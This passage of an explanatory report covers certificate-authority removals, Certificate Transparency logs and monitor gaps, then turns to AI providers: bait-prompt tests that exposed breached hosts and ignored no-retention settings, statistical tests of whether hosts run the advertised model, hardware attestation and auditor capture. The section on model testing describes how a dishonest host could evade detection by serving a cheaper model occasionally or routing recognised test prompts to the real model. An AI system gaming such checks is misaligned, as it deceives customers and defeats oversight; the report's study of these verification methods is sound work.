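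### Who pays for a removal

Much of the work caused by removing eMudhra fell to customers who had done nothing wrong. The company told the root programs that about 30,800 certificates under the first root belonged to a single group of customers in the United States. As far as anyone knows, none of those certificates came from the weak intermediates. But Google announced on 20 October that it would remove the root a week later, so the customers had to replace them all. They switched to eMudhra's second root, and the company asked for time to complete the move. Because of Google's November cutoff, the customers would then have to find another CA at their next renewal.

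The removal also disrupted some public services in India. Mozilla's ticket on the weak keys, *eMudhra*, is linked to complaints that Firefox would not open two government sites, the registration portal for small businesses and the site of the Telecommunication Engineering Centre. Officials described the effect on Indian websites as limited and temporary.

Google could act within days partly because few websites depended on eMudhra. Removing Symantec took 21 months, and the Dutch government got DigiNotar's removal delayed by a week, although users were in at least as much danger as in eMudhra's case. How fast root programs remove a CA therefore depends on the number and importance of its dependants as well as the danger to users.

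Sectigo's root made the same weak intermediates acceptable to software around the world, but browser makers blocked the cross-signed certificates and left the root in place. This was sensible for browsers, because the narrow block gave the same protection as removing the root without harming Sectigo's customers. Owners of software without a block list had to either delete the root and lose access to some legitimate sites, or keep it and stay exposed.

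Long dependence on a member delays the decision to remove it. Even then, the removal takes effect only where copies of the list have been updated. If 99 per cent of copies update within a day, an attacker can still use the removed member against the other 1 per cent, which may include machines that nobody maintains.

Some AI directories already have this weakness. If the MCP Registry's operators remove a harmful tool, it could remain in an application's copy of the registry until the next refresh. Agents that use the A2A protocol are more directly exposed, because their list of trusted roots may be an old copy. An agent running in an old container could still accept a certificate signed with the eMudhra key.

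## What does Certificate Transparency reveal, and what does it miss?

Outsiders took seven weeks to notice DigiNotar's false certificates because only DigiNotar could see what it had issued. Certificate Transparency (CT) puts that information in public logs, whose operators can add entries but cannot remove or change old ones without leaving evidence. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces the idea to the DigiNotar break-in.

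### From the CA to the log to the browser

A new certificate now passes through several organisations:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate but which browsers will not accept, and submits it to several logs.
2. Each log checks that the precertificate chains to a root it recognises, which keeps out spam. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to publish the entry within a fixed time. The limit is typically 24 hours, but logs of a newer design have at most one minute.
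3. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and signs it.
4. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the signatures on the SCTs. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* demands two for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one. At least two must come from different log operators.
5. Monitors, which are programs that download every new entry, search the logs for particular names. A bank can run its own monitor or sign up for alerts from someone else's.

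The browser checks only that the logs have promised to include the certificate. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* found no major browser that checks whether the certificate is in the log. Such a check would slow the connection and reveal to the log's operator which site the person was visiting.

Chrome also stops requiring SCTs if it goes 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs, because it would otherwise reject good certificates from logs that are too new for its old list. Some app developers have copied Chrome's list into their own software, and Google offers them a frozen version so that their apps keep working. The frozen list includes imitation logs whose keys anybody can download, so any certificate can pass the check without appearing in a real log.

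Until 2026, Chrome's rules allowed a CA to issue an unlogged certificate, though the browser would refuse it. Since 15 June 2026, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting, CAs have had to submit every website precertificate to at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate. DigiCert began on 1 June and included its test certificates. The change is most useful for software such as git, which accepts unlogged certificates. But the rule won't stop someone who has stolen a CA's key from issuing unlogged certificates, and it wouldn't have stopped anyone who had worked out eMudhra's weak keys.

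### The mathematics of a log

A log must be able to prove that it contains a certificate without sending the reader every other entry. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint called a hash. CT uses SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

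The log arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. With eight entries, the log's software first hashes each entry to get H1 to H8. It then combines them in pairs until one hash is left:

- H12 = hash(H1, H2), and likewise H34, H56 and H78
- H1234 = hash(H12, H34), and H5678 = hash(H56, H78)
- root = hash(H1234, H5678)

This root is a hash, unrelated to a root certificate. The operator signs it together with the number of entries to produce a signed tree head.

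Suppose a reader has certificate 3 and the signed tree head. To prove that the certificate is in the log, the operator sends only H4, H12 and H5678. This is an inclusion proof, which the reader checks as follows:

1. Hash the certificate to get H3.
2. Combine H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Combine H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Combine H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, the certificate is in the tree. Eight is 2³, so the proof takes three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

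A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a reader saved the root, hash(H1234, H56), when the log had six entries. Once the log has eight, the operator sends H1234, H56 and H78. The reader hashes the first two together and should get the saved root. The reader then hashes H56 with H78, hashes H1234 with the result, and should get the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries have not changed.

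The tree is sensitive enough to catch accidental errors. On 30 June 2021 the monitor Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, because the root it computed from the first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the one DigiCert had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how the monitor's developer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose hash in the tree differed from the correct hash by a single bit. The cause was probably faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

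DigiCert could not repair the log because it had already signed the wrong root. A repair would have required a certificate that produced the damaged hash, and *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) describes finding one as computationally infeasible.

### Detecting is not preventing

These proofs show that a certificate is in the log and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the CA should have issued it. An attacker who tricks a CA into issuing a certificate for a bank's name gets SCTs like anyone else, and browsers accept the certificate. The bank can only find it in the log afterwards and ask the CA to revoke it.

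Preventing a false certificate takes measures other than Certificate Transparency. An attacker can divert internet traffic so that the CA's check of a domain reaches the attacker's server instead of the owner's. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* mentions one such attack that caused direct losses of about $2 million. As one preventive measure, CAs must now repeat the check from several places on the internet, because an attacker can rarely divert traffic everywhere at once.

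Detection still has some preventive effect, because a CA that expects to be caught has a reason to take care. Root programs used logged certificates as evidence against Symantec, for instance. But detection does little to deter an attacker who needs a certificate for only one afternoon. If a log takes 24 hours to publish an entry and a monitor takes another day to process it, the attack may be over before the domain owner can find out.

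Logs also don't show how a CA checked an applicant. The check can take less than a second, and if a bug later turns up in the CA's software, outsiders cannot tell which checks succeeded. Google is exploring a system that would keep the proof of domain control public so that anyone could repeat the check later, but it has not set a date.

The logs are useful for more than catching false certificates. For example, Hurst used them to count the website certificates that depend on P-256 keys, and his result was close to Google's. Without public logs, website owners would have had to rely on Google's figure for how much of the web its ban affected.

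### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a free Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up where websites are. Anyone impersonating the service could see which sites people wanted to visit and send them to false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency that is also a CA, issued twelve certificates for the address without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but nobody drew attention to them until someone posted about them on the technology forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

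Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. The dates suggest carelessness more than a plot, since Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. But one stayed valid for more than three months, and Fina had still not revoked three when the public found out.

Microsoft's was the only large root program that trusted Fina, so users of Chrome, Firefox and Apple devices were safe under default settings. Microsoft began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it.

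Cloudflare should have been better placed than almost any company to notice, because it operates its own logs and runs a monitor that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. Even for ordinary names, it had too little filtering to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number it orders itself. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains. Staff then misjudged two private reports before a message on a public mailing list got their attention.

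Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Most software that looks up addresses does not require certificates to be logged, so the certificates would have worked with that software even if Fina had not logged them.

The logs could not show whether anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said that the private keys had never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had rerouted traffic for 1.1.1.1 on a large scale, but it could not have seen an attacker on the victim's own network.

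Once Cloudflare looked, it knew immediately that the certificates were false, because it had never asked Fina for any. Every certificate names a site, and the site's owner can tell whether the certificate was requested. A log of AI systems would often have nobody who could check an entry this way.

### How much do monitors miss?

CAs added about 15 million records a day to the logs in 2022, up from 6 million in 2018. Few website owners can read the logs themselves, so most rely on a monitoring service.

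Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, tested six of these monitors for 52 days in early 2020. Each day they searched all six for certificates belonging to almost 4,000 randomly chosen domains. No complete list existed to compare with, so they pooled the results from all six, 964,050 certificates in total, and counted how many each monitor had missed.

| Monitor | Missed at least once | Never returned | Main cause |
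|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | None | Delay |
| Google Monitor | 9.9% | 2.1% | Delay, and a fault with short-lived certificates |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | Delay |
| SSLMate Spotter (Cert Spotter) | 32.2% | None | Searches that ended in an error message |
| Entrust Search | 64.5% | 53.7% | A limit of 5,000 results per search |
| Facebook Monitor | 65.7% | 39.9% | Lost entries when results ran to several pages |

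The last column matters more to a website owner who can wait, because a certificate that turns up late can still be revoked. Almost all of the late certificates reached crt.sh within six days, though an attacker can do a lot in that time. The permanent gaps are worse. Entrust's search was case-sensitive and browsers are not, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate for a bank from that search by mixing capitals into the bank's name.

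The gaps are probably larger than the test showed, because a certificate that all six monitors missed would not appear in the pool. The test is also nearly seven years old. Google has since closed its monitor, and the teams behind the others have had time to fix the faults that Sun and colleagues reported to them.

Andrew Ayer, the developer of Cert Spotter, objected strongly to an earlier study with similar findings. He was replying to Kimura (2023), who had asked a mailing list about the study in *Reliability of Monitors*. Ayer said the researchers had read only the first page of his service's results, had counted certificates that no browser would accept, and could not show him one valid certificate that was really missing. He sells the service, but the 2024 results partly support his objections, because Cert Spotter eventually returned everything in the pool.

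No organisation regularly inspects the monitors. Another participant in the discussion thought customers should rely on their contracts, but that would not help people who use a free service. Sun and colleagues propose "watchers", programs that would compare the results of several monitors and publish any discrepancies.

Sometimes a monitor can't download a log's entries as fast as the log grows. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), a user complained in April 2025 that he could download about 70 entries a second from a DigiCert log that was growing by about 120 a second. He already had a backlog of 100 million entries, which would have grown by more than four million a day at those rates.

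### Who approves the logs?

Google decides which logs Chrome accepts. An operator applies in public, and Google then tests whether the log is reliable, append-only and the same "from every point of view". A log that passes joins Chrome's list, but CAs can't safely depend on it until every copy of Chrome that still requires SCTs has the new list, which can take up to ten weeks. The *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets Google remove a log "at any time, and for any reason", much as Google's root policy does for CAs.

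Other browser makers provide only a limited check on these decisions. Apple has its own policy, but Mozilla has no application process and accepts the logs on Google's list (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*), although it can disqualify a log independently. If Google approved a log by mistake, Firefox would therefore usually accept it too.

There are seven or eight approved log operators, far fewer than there are CAs. They include Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, which are also among the CAs that the logs are supposed to expose. Chrome requires SCTs from two different operators, so a dishonest CA with its own log would still need help from another company to hide a certificate.

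Until 2022, Chrome required every certificate to have a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) from a Google log, so a failure at Google could have delayed new certificates for the whole web. Hardenize, a security company, welcomed the end of the rule but warned that the system needed more log operators.

### Why logs fail

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's useful life. In six cases, the log had issued signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) for certificates it never published. In four, the operator signed contradictory tree heads. In other cases, logs published entries late or went offline for days.

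Ayer attributes none of these failures to a dishonest operator. Most of the known causes were poor software design or unsuitable databases, and cosmic rays probably caused two. Only one was a security breach, in which an outsider could have obtained a log's private key. Four causes remain unknown, though Ayer suspects the same design fault that caused several of the others. A log with that fault issues promises to publish certificates at a faster rate than it can add the certificates to the tree. He estimates that better software would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the failures.

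An incident in August 2026 shows the benefit of the newer designs. Submissions to a log called Tuscolo rose from about 20 a second to several hundred, and the log rejected most of them for half an hour. Its operator, Valsorda (2026), reports in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that every certificate the log accepted was still published within the promised minute. CAs could try again or use a different log.

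Google retires a log for serious faults even if they look accidental, because it cannot tell an accident from an attempt to hide a certificate. This is stricter than its treatment of CAs, which can file an incident report and promise repairs, but retiring a log also causes much less disruption than removing a CA. Certificates with an SCT from the retired log keep working as long as another of their SCTs comes from a log that Google still approves. No website went down when Yeti 2022 failed. If a root program could remove a CA with so little disruption, it would have had no reason to give Symantec 21 months.

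### A log with two histories

A dishonest log operator could defeat the system in two ways. It could give a CA an SCT for a false certificate and never publish the certificate, so that browsers accept it while monitors find nothing. Or it could keep two versions of its tree and show the false certificate only to the victim. Each version would pass its consistency proofs, because the proofs only compare a tree with earlier states of itself.

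Readers could uncover the second trick by exchanging the tree heads they have received, a proposal known as gossip. If two trees have the same number of entries but different roots, the operator has signed contradictory statements and cannot deny it. Gossip does not help with the first trick, because an operator that leaves a certificate out of the log can still show every reader the same tree.

Chrome has a partial remedy for the missing certificates. Some users agree to share SCTs from sites they visit, and a Google service checks a random selection against the logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* tested these checks and gossip using a program that searches for possible attacks on a protocol. It found that ordinary CT could identify the guilty party only if the log was honest. Chrome's checks could remove the need for that assumption, but gossip could not. The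 result applies to a simplified model in which the relevant SCTs reach the checker. In practice, SCTs used to attack one person who has not opted in may never be checked, and other browsers have no equivalent.

### What the logs give away

Publishing all certificates also publishes the domain names in them. A company that orders a certificate for an unannounced product or an internal payroll system reveals to competitors and hackers that the site exists. Blagov and Helm (2020) list domain name leaks among the threats that CT introduced.

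A domain owner can keep individual names out of the log with a wildcard certificate, which covers every address under a domain without naming any. But anyone who steals its key can impersonate all of them. Some CAs have instead logged certificates with part of the name replaced by a question mark. Two of the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested mishandled these, so owners relying on those monitors might have missed their own certificates. A log cannot easily hide a name from strangers while letting the owner's monitor search for it.

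### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browser makers now plan to combine the certificate and the log because quantum computers could one day forge the signatures that websites use. Signatures that resist quantum computers can be more than 20 times as large, and a secure connection in Chrome often relies on more than five. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, so five could grow from 320 bytes to more than 6,400.

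With a Merkle Tree Certificate (MTC), the CA puts a large batch of certificates into a Merkle tree and signs the tree head once, instead of signing each certificate separately. The website then sends the browser an inclusion proof. For a batch of about a million certificates, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof can replace the CA's signatures and the separate SCTs, but the server must still sign something to prove that it holds its private key.

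A browser can check such a short proof only if it already has the tree head. According to *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026), each site will therefore get two versions of its certificate, a "slow" one that works immediately and a "fast" one that typically follows a couple of hours later.

The design closes one gap in CT. At present a log operator promises to publish a certificate and may fail to do so, but an MTC does not exist until the CA has put it in the tree. A CA could still show different trees to different people, so other organisations, called cosigners, will also sign the tree heads to make this harder. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, invited applications for test cosigners from July 2026.

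On 3 December 2026 Google said it was working with CAs to make MTCs available "very early next year", and that most other major browsers had announced support. Ristić expects the rollout to reach full production around the end of 2027. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google plans to start with companies that run approved CT logs and had a usable one before February 2026. It will then open a separate root store that accepts only MTCs. The few organisations that run today's logs will therefore have a head start in the new system, and Google will again choose who joins them.

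Older software will not support MTCs, so Ristić expects some sites to need up to four certificates at once. The owners of those sites will have to watch the new trees as well as the existing logs, because a monitor that checks only the existing logs could miss a false MTC.

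## How can outsiders tell when an AI provider breaks its commitments?

Once Cloudflare looked at the twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the public logs contained all the evidence it needed against Fina. An AI provider can break a promise without leaving public evidence. If it promises to delete each customer's prompt (the text sent to a model) but secretly keeps a copy, the only trace is on its own servers. Outsiders therefore have to create their own evidence, as one research team did on a large scale in 2026 by planting bait.

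### Two million prompts with bait inside

Between July and November 2026, Dragos, an American industrial security company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that three providers had been breached, that prompts had been stolen and that some providers had ignored customers' privacy settings.

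The secrets in the prompts were web links, server names, passwords and working access keys for Amazon's cloud service (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The keys opened only empty accounts in which Amazon recorded every action. Dragos counted any use of a secret, such as opening a link or trying a key, as a detection. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, Dragos could trace its use to that prompt and to the request's model, route and privacy setting.

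An attempt to use a key is stronger evidence than an opened link. A stranger who tries a key from a rented server has almost certainly stolen it or bought it from a thief. An opened link may mean only that a provider's software visits addresses it finds in prompts. Dragos recorded large American providers doing this too.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three companies that host models, the earliest in mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including about two hundred Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. According to the article, they almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, because the same systems handled both.

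Some of those stolen keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's system. If so, no promise about what happens to a prompt afterwards could have protected the keys. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts were marked for Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a setting under which the provider should not store a prompt after answering it.

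Other leaks happened without a break-in. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes an open marketplace where sellers offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and read what customers sent. One person in France, apparently at home, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos's servers with them.

Customers may not know that such sellers are involved. Dragos mapped the companies between a customer and a model by sending slightly faulty requests. Each company passed back the next one's error message with its own wrapping added. Dragos also included image links in the requests, which revealed the address of any system that fetched them. Several hundred of the about two thousand routes it traced passed through a system it could not identify. One router, a service that passes requests on to other providers, was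 sending some traffic to the marketplace without telling its customers.

The third group of findings concerned a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name in its post. The lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They opened the links in about two thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection", so these privacy settings evidently did not prevent it.

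### OpenRouter removes three providers

Much of this trade passes through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes each request to a company hosting the chosen model. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, reports that it lists more than 600 models and 80 providers. On 22 November, three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for one model. Researchers had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution.

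The withdrawal of zero data retention (ZDR) status takes effect quickly because OpenRouter's software applies the list directly. When a customer asks for ZDR, the software sends the request only to endpoints that have the status. Unlike with eMudhra's root, no old copies of the list remain on forgotten devices. However, the withdrawal doesn't protect people who reach the same providers directly or through another marketplace.

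Those people could not learn which providers to avoid. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three providers, and OpenRouter had still not named them by 1 December, though it said it had notified all customers who might be affected. Dragos has not named its three breached providers either, and neither company has said whether the two groups are the same.

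Browser makers are much more open than OpenRouter about whom they remove. Google gave few reasons for dropping Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, but it named both, identified the roots and gave a date. Other root programs could then decide whether to follow, and website owners could find another CA. OpenRouter's rivals can't copy its decision without repeating its investigation. Somebody could compare old and new copies of its provider list, but a missing provider may have left for ordinary business reasons.

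Naming a provider right away could invite attacks while it still has a security hole, and OpenRouter may lack proof that would stand up in court. These reasons could justify waiting days or a few weeks, but they are weaker once the provider has repaired its systems or OpenRouter has stopped doing business with it.

OpenRouter instead encourages providers to publish their own accounts, and links to notices from three of them. Novita's notice covers requests for models made by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Phala calls its notice a preliminary incident report. Together's covers prompts leaked in June and July, a period that began before Dragos had sent any bait. The notices don't show that these three are the providers OpenRouter removed. Other affected providers have published nothing, so a company that comes forward may look worse than one that stays silent. Root programs reduce this problem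 by requiring every CA to file a public report.

Rašić advises choosing exact providers and no longer relying on the ZDR setting, which he calls "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". He also argues that the affair was "no security breach" because the system worked as designed. His argument fits the resellers and the Chinese lab, but not the three providers with attackers inside.

### MiniMax's explanation

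OpenRouter named MiniMax in an email warning to its users. The email said third parties might have read prompts and answers sent through MiniMax's models, and advised users to replace their keys, according to 송's *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026). Somebody had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after researchers sent them. Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company behind the exposure, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

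*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, summarises the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November. According to MiniMax, a security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged the links and automatically opened some of them. The company said it had since switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the opened links, it said it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

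This could explain most of the automatic visits, although a delay of two to five days is long for a system meant to catch dangerous links. It doesn't explain what happened twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt to the unnamed lab's model, when somebody posted the link from that prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

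A log containing only links would be enough to explain this, so it doesn't prove, as KBY Technologies claims, that the lab had kept the whole prompt. If the lab was MiniMax, employees looking into Dragos's complaint most likely found the link in the security log and shared it with colleagues. Even then, the company kept part of a prompt for weeks. Atlas Cloud, which resells several MiniMax models, advises treating any secret sent to them as exposed. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* is right to repeat this advice, because a private link can open a confidential document.

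### How many prompts does a test need?

OpenRouter plans to adapt Dragos's method and run such tests continuously. The number of prompts it needs depends on how often a provider leaks and on how often somebody then uses what leaked. Let p be the share of prompts that leak and a the share of leaked secrets that somebody tries. If the leaks are independent, the chance that n test prompts produce at least one detection is

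1 − (1 − pa)ⁿ

Suppose a provider leaks one prompt in a thousand and somebody acts on every leak. Each test prompt then has a 0.001 chance of revealing a leak, so 3,000 test prompts have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If somebody acts on only one leak in ten, the chance per prompt falls to 0.0001, and the same confidence takes 30,000 prompts. If a lab opens half of the links it receives, five prompts would detect it with 97 per cent probability.

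Testing all 80 of OpenRouter's providers with 30,000 prompts each would take 2.4 million prompts, slightly more than Dragos sent. If each prompt cost, say, a tenth of a cent, the total would be $2,400, so cost is unlikely to stop a marketplace or regulator from running the tests.

The assumption of independence matters more. In the largest breach Dragos found, the attacker took everything for short periods and apparently nothing in between. If a provider's breach lasted for a single period of 43 minutes in a 30-day month, about a thousandth of the time, a tester who sent all 3,000 prompts within one randomly chosen minute would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. Prompts spread evenly over the month would be about 14 minutes apart, and about three would fall within the breach.

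The test can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out, because it measures only the product pa. It gives the same clean result whether the provider never leaks or the thief never uses the bait. Someone who steals prompts to train a rival model has no reason to try the keys, and a careful thief might recognise that a key belongs to a test account.

### Is the host running the model it advertises?

Customers also rely on hosts to run the right model. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, any company can host the model. Hosts can save money by storing the weights less precisely, which sometimes makes the answers worse. Customers see only text, and even an unaltered model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single odd reply is weak evidence that the host changed the model.

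Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It works roughly as follows:

1. The tester runs the published weights and collects several answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and collects the same number of answers.
3. A program scores the similarity of every pair of answers, for example by counting the positions at which both have the same character. It adds the average score within the first group to the average within the second, and subtracts twice the average between the groups. The result should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model.
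4. The program mixes all the answers together, divides them at random and repeats the calculation many times. If the real result is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones, the tester concludes that the host's answers differ.

With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, it showed that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the published weights. At the test's 5 per cent false-alarm rate, only one or two of 31 unaltered endpoints would fail by chance, too few to explain the result.

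A failed test shows that a host's answers differ from those of a trusted copy of the model, but not why. The host may have compressed the model to save money, added hidden instructions or made a mistake in its software. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models, because only the companies that make them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have a trusted copy. Customers can still compare a closed service's answers with those it gave a month earlier, which may reveal an unannounced change.

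A dishonest host can make the test much harder. If it uses a cheaper model for only one request in ten, the difference between the groups shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. The host might also recognise the test prompts and send those to the real model. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests relying on text alone were weak against such tricks.

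In September 2025, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, sent the same requests to its own service and to other firms hosting the model, then published a comparison that named each firm. The requests tested whether the model called outside tools, such as a search program, when it should and whether it filled in the calls correctly. Some hosts' versions called tools only about a quarter as often as Moonshot's did.

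Moonshot's comparison of companies hosting Kimi K2 is more useful to someone building an agent than a statistical difference, because a missed tool call can stop the agent from working. It proves that a host's service performed differently on those tasks, but not that the host used different weights. Moonshot also published advice on correcting common software faults, which suggests that it suspected mistakes more than fraud. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2 too, so it benefits when competitors do badly, but it released the testing tool and anyone could repeat the comparison.

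### Hardware that reports what it runs

Outside tests sample a provider's behaviour, while hardware attestation is meant to show directly what software a server is running. A chip in the server holds a private key that the server's owner should not be able to extract. When the server starts, the chip records a hash of the software and signs it. Before sending any data, a customer's device can check the signature against the chip maker's key, much as a browser checks a certificate chain.

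Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple puts the hash of every software version for these servers in an append-only public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers with a logged version can read it. If Apple installed a version that kept users' prompts without logging it, phones would refuse to send requests to servers running it. If Apple logged that version first, researchers would have a chance to find the change.

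This would have given some protection against the largest breach that Dragos found, because a thief where requests enter the provider's systems would have copied only encrypted requests. But requests have to stay encrypted until they reach the attested server, so a marketplace between the user and the provider would have to either forward prompts it can't read or run on attested servers itself.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip signed the hash of specific software. It doesn't prove that the software is free of faults or that the model gives good answers. It also relies on the chip maker, whose key has the same role as a root certificate, and on the chip's own key staying secret. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with Intel processors. On servers with AMD processors,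 it extracted other secret keys from protected software. The attacker has to attach a device to the server's memory, which a dishonest host can do but a remote hacker cannot.

Apple designs the chip, writes the server software, runs the log and makes the phone that checks it. Outsiders can inspect much of this, but they have no equivalent of a second root program that might reach a different conclusion.

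### What a public log of AI providers could hold

A log of AI providers could be a single dated record of decisions and events now scattered across company blogs, private emails and government files. The value of each type of entry would depend on whether anyone could notice that it was false or missing.

| Entry | What it would record | Who could notice a false or missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who approved a provider, for what purpose and until when | The body that gave the approval |
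| Model version | A hash of the weights and the dates of use | Anyone with the weights; for closed models, usually only the provider |
| Evaluation | Who tested which version, how, and with what result | An evaluator able to repeat the test |
| Incident | What happened, when the provider found out and whom it affected | Affected customers, or researchers who use bait |
| Removal | Who removed the provider, when and why | The provider and its customers |

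Publishing removals would be the easiest first step, because OpenRouter already knows which three providers it dropped. Even an entry with only the provider's name, the date and a general reason would let other marketplaces ask questions.

Logging model versions could be useful even for closed models. A hash of the weights reveals nothing practical about them, but a provider that logs one cannot later claim to have run a different file without contradicting its own record. Customers would still need attestation to know that the logged file produced the answer they received. Competitors could also use the log to see how often a company updates its models, much as certificate logs reveal the names of unannounced websites.

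Incident entries would be the least complete, because providers can fail to report incidents even when an append-only log makes existing entries hard to delete. The three breached providers could not have reported attacks they did not know about. Even a provider that knows about an attack may choose not to report it, so the results of outside tests would have to be added to the log as well as used to check it.

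No type of log entry would show how a model behaves. A certificate contains everything the browser needs from the CA, so logging the certificate records the CA's full statement. A hash of a model's weights only identifies a file. Nobody can use it to predict how the model will answer a new prompt, and even people with the full weights usually have to run the model to find out. The answer also depends on hidden instructions, randomness and the tools the provider connects, so two services with the same logged hash could treat the same customer differently.

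An evaluation entry is better evidence, but it covers only a sample of answers given under test conditions. If an evaluator tries 3,000 prompts and records no harmful answers in the log, the true rate for similar prompts could still be about one in a thousand. A service that handles a million such prompts a day could then give about 1,000 harmful answers daily.

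## Can CAs, auditors or browser makers capture the rules?

Outside tests are worth little if the testers depend on the company they test, or if that company writes the rules they apply. Capture means steering a registry's decisions to favour those it governs or those who run it, at the expense of those who rely on it. The Web PKI is vulnerable to capture in several ways. CAs choose and pay their own auditors and vote on the rules they must follow, and Google, which polices CAs, also competes with them.

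### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Root programs accept two kinds of yearly audit. In WebTrust audits, accounting firms licensed by the professional body CPA Canada examine CAs against published criteria. In the other kind, certification firms approved by a national accreditation body examine CAs against standards written by ETSI, a European standards organisation.

In a WebTrust audit, the CA's managers first state in writing that the company met the criteria over a period of up to a year. The auditor reads the CA's procedures, interviews staff, visits its secure rooms and examines a sample of records and certificates, then gives an opinion on the managers' statement. If a control fell short, the auditor can qualify the opinion and name the shortfall. The CA must publish the report within three months, and the next audit period must begin when the last one ended. The auditor's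 working papers, which record the tests and their results, stay private.

In *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet*, Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller cite an industry insider who said that audits can cost a CA up to $150,000 a year, on top of the cost of infrastructure and evidence collection. The CA chooses and pays the audit firm, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient, and a CA that dislikes an opinion can look for another auditor.

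Sampling would let faults through even if every auditor were honest. If a CA issues 100,000 certificates in a year, 60 of them faulty, and the auditor examines 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding even one faulty certificate is 1 − 0.9994⁶⁰, or about 3.5 per cent. The Baseline Requirements also make each CA check at least 3 per cent of its own certificates. In this example, that would give an 84 per cent chance of drawing at least one faulty certificate, but a dishonest CA would be checking itself. A backdated certificate like WoSign's might also pass inspection, because it looks like an ordinary older one.

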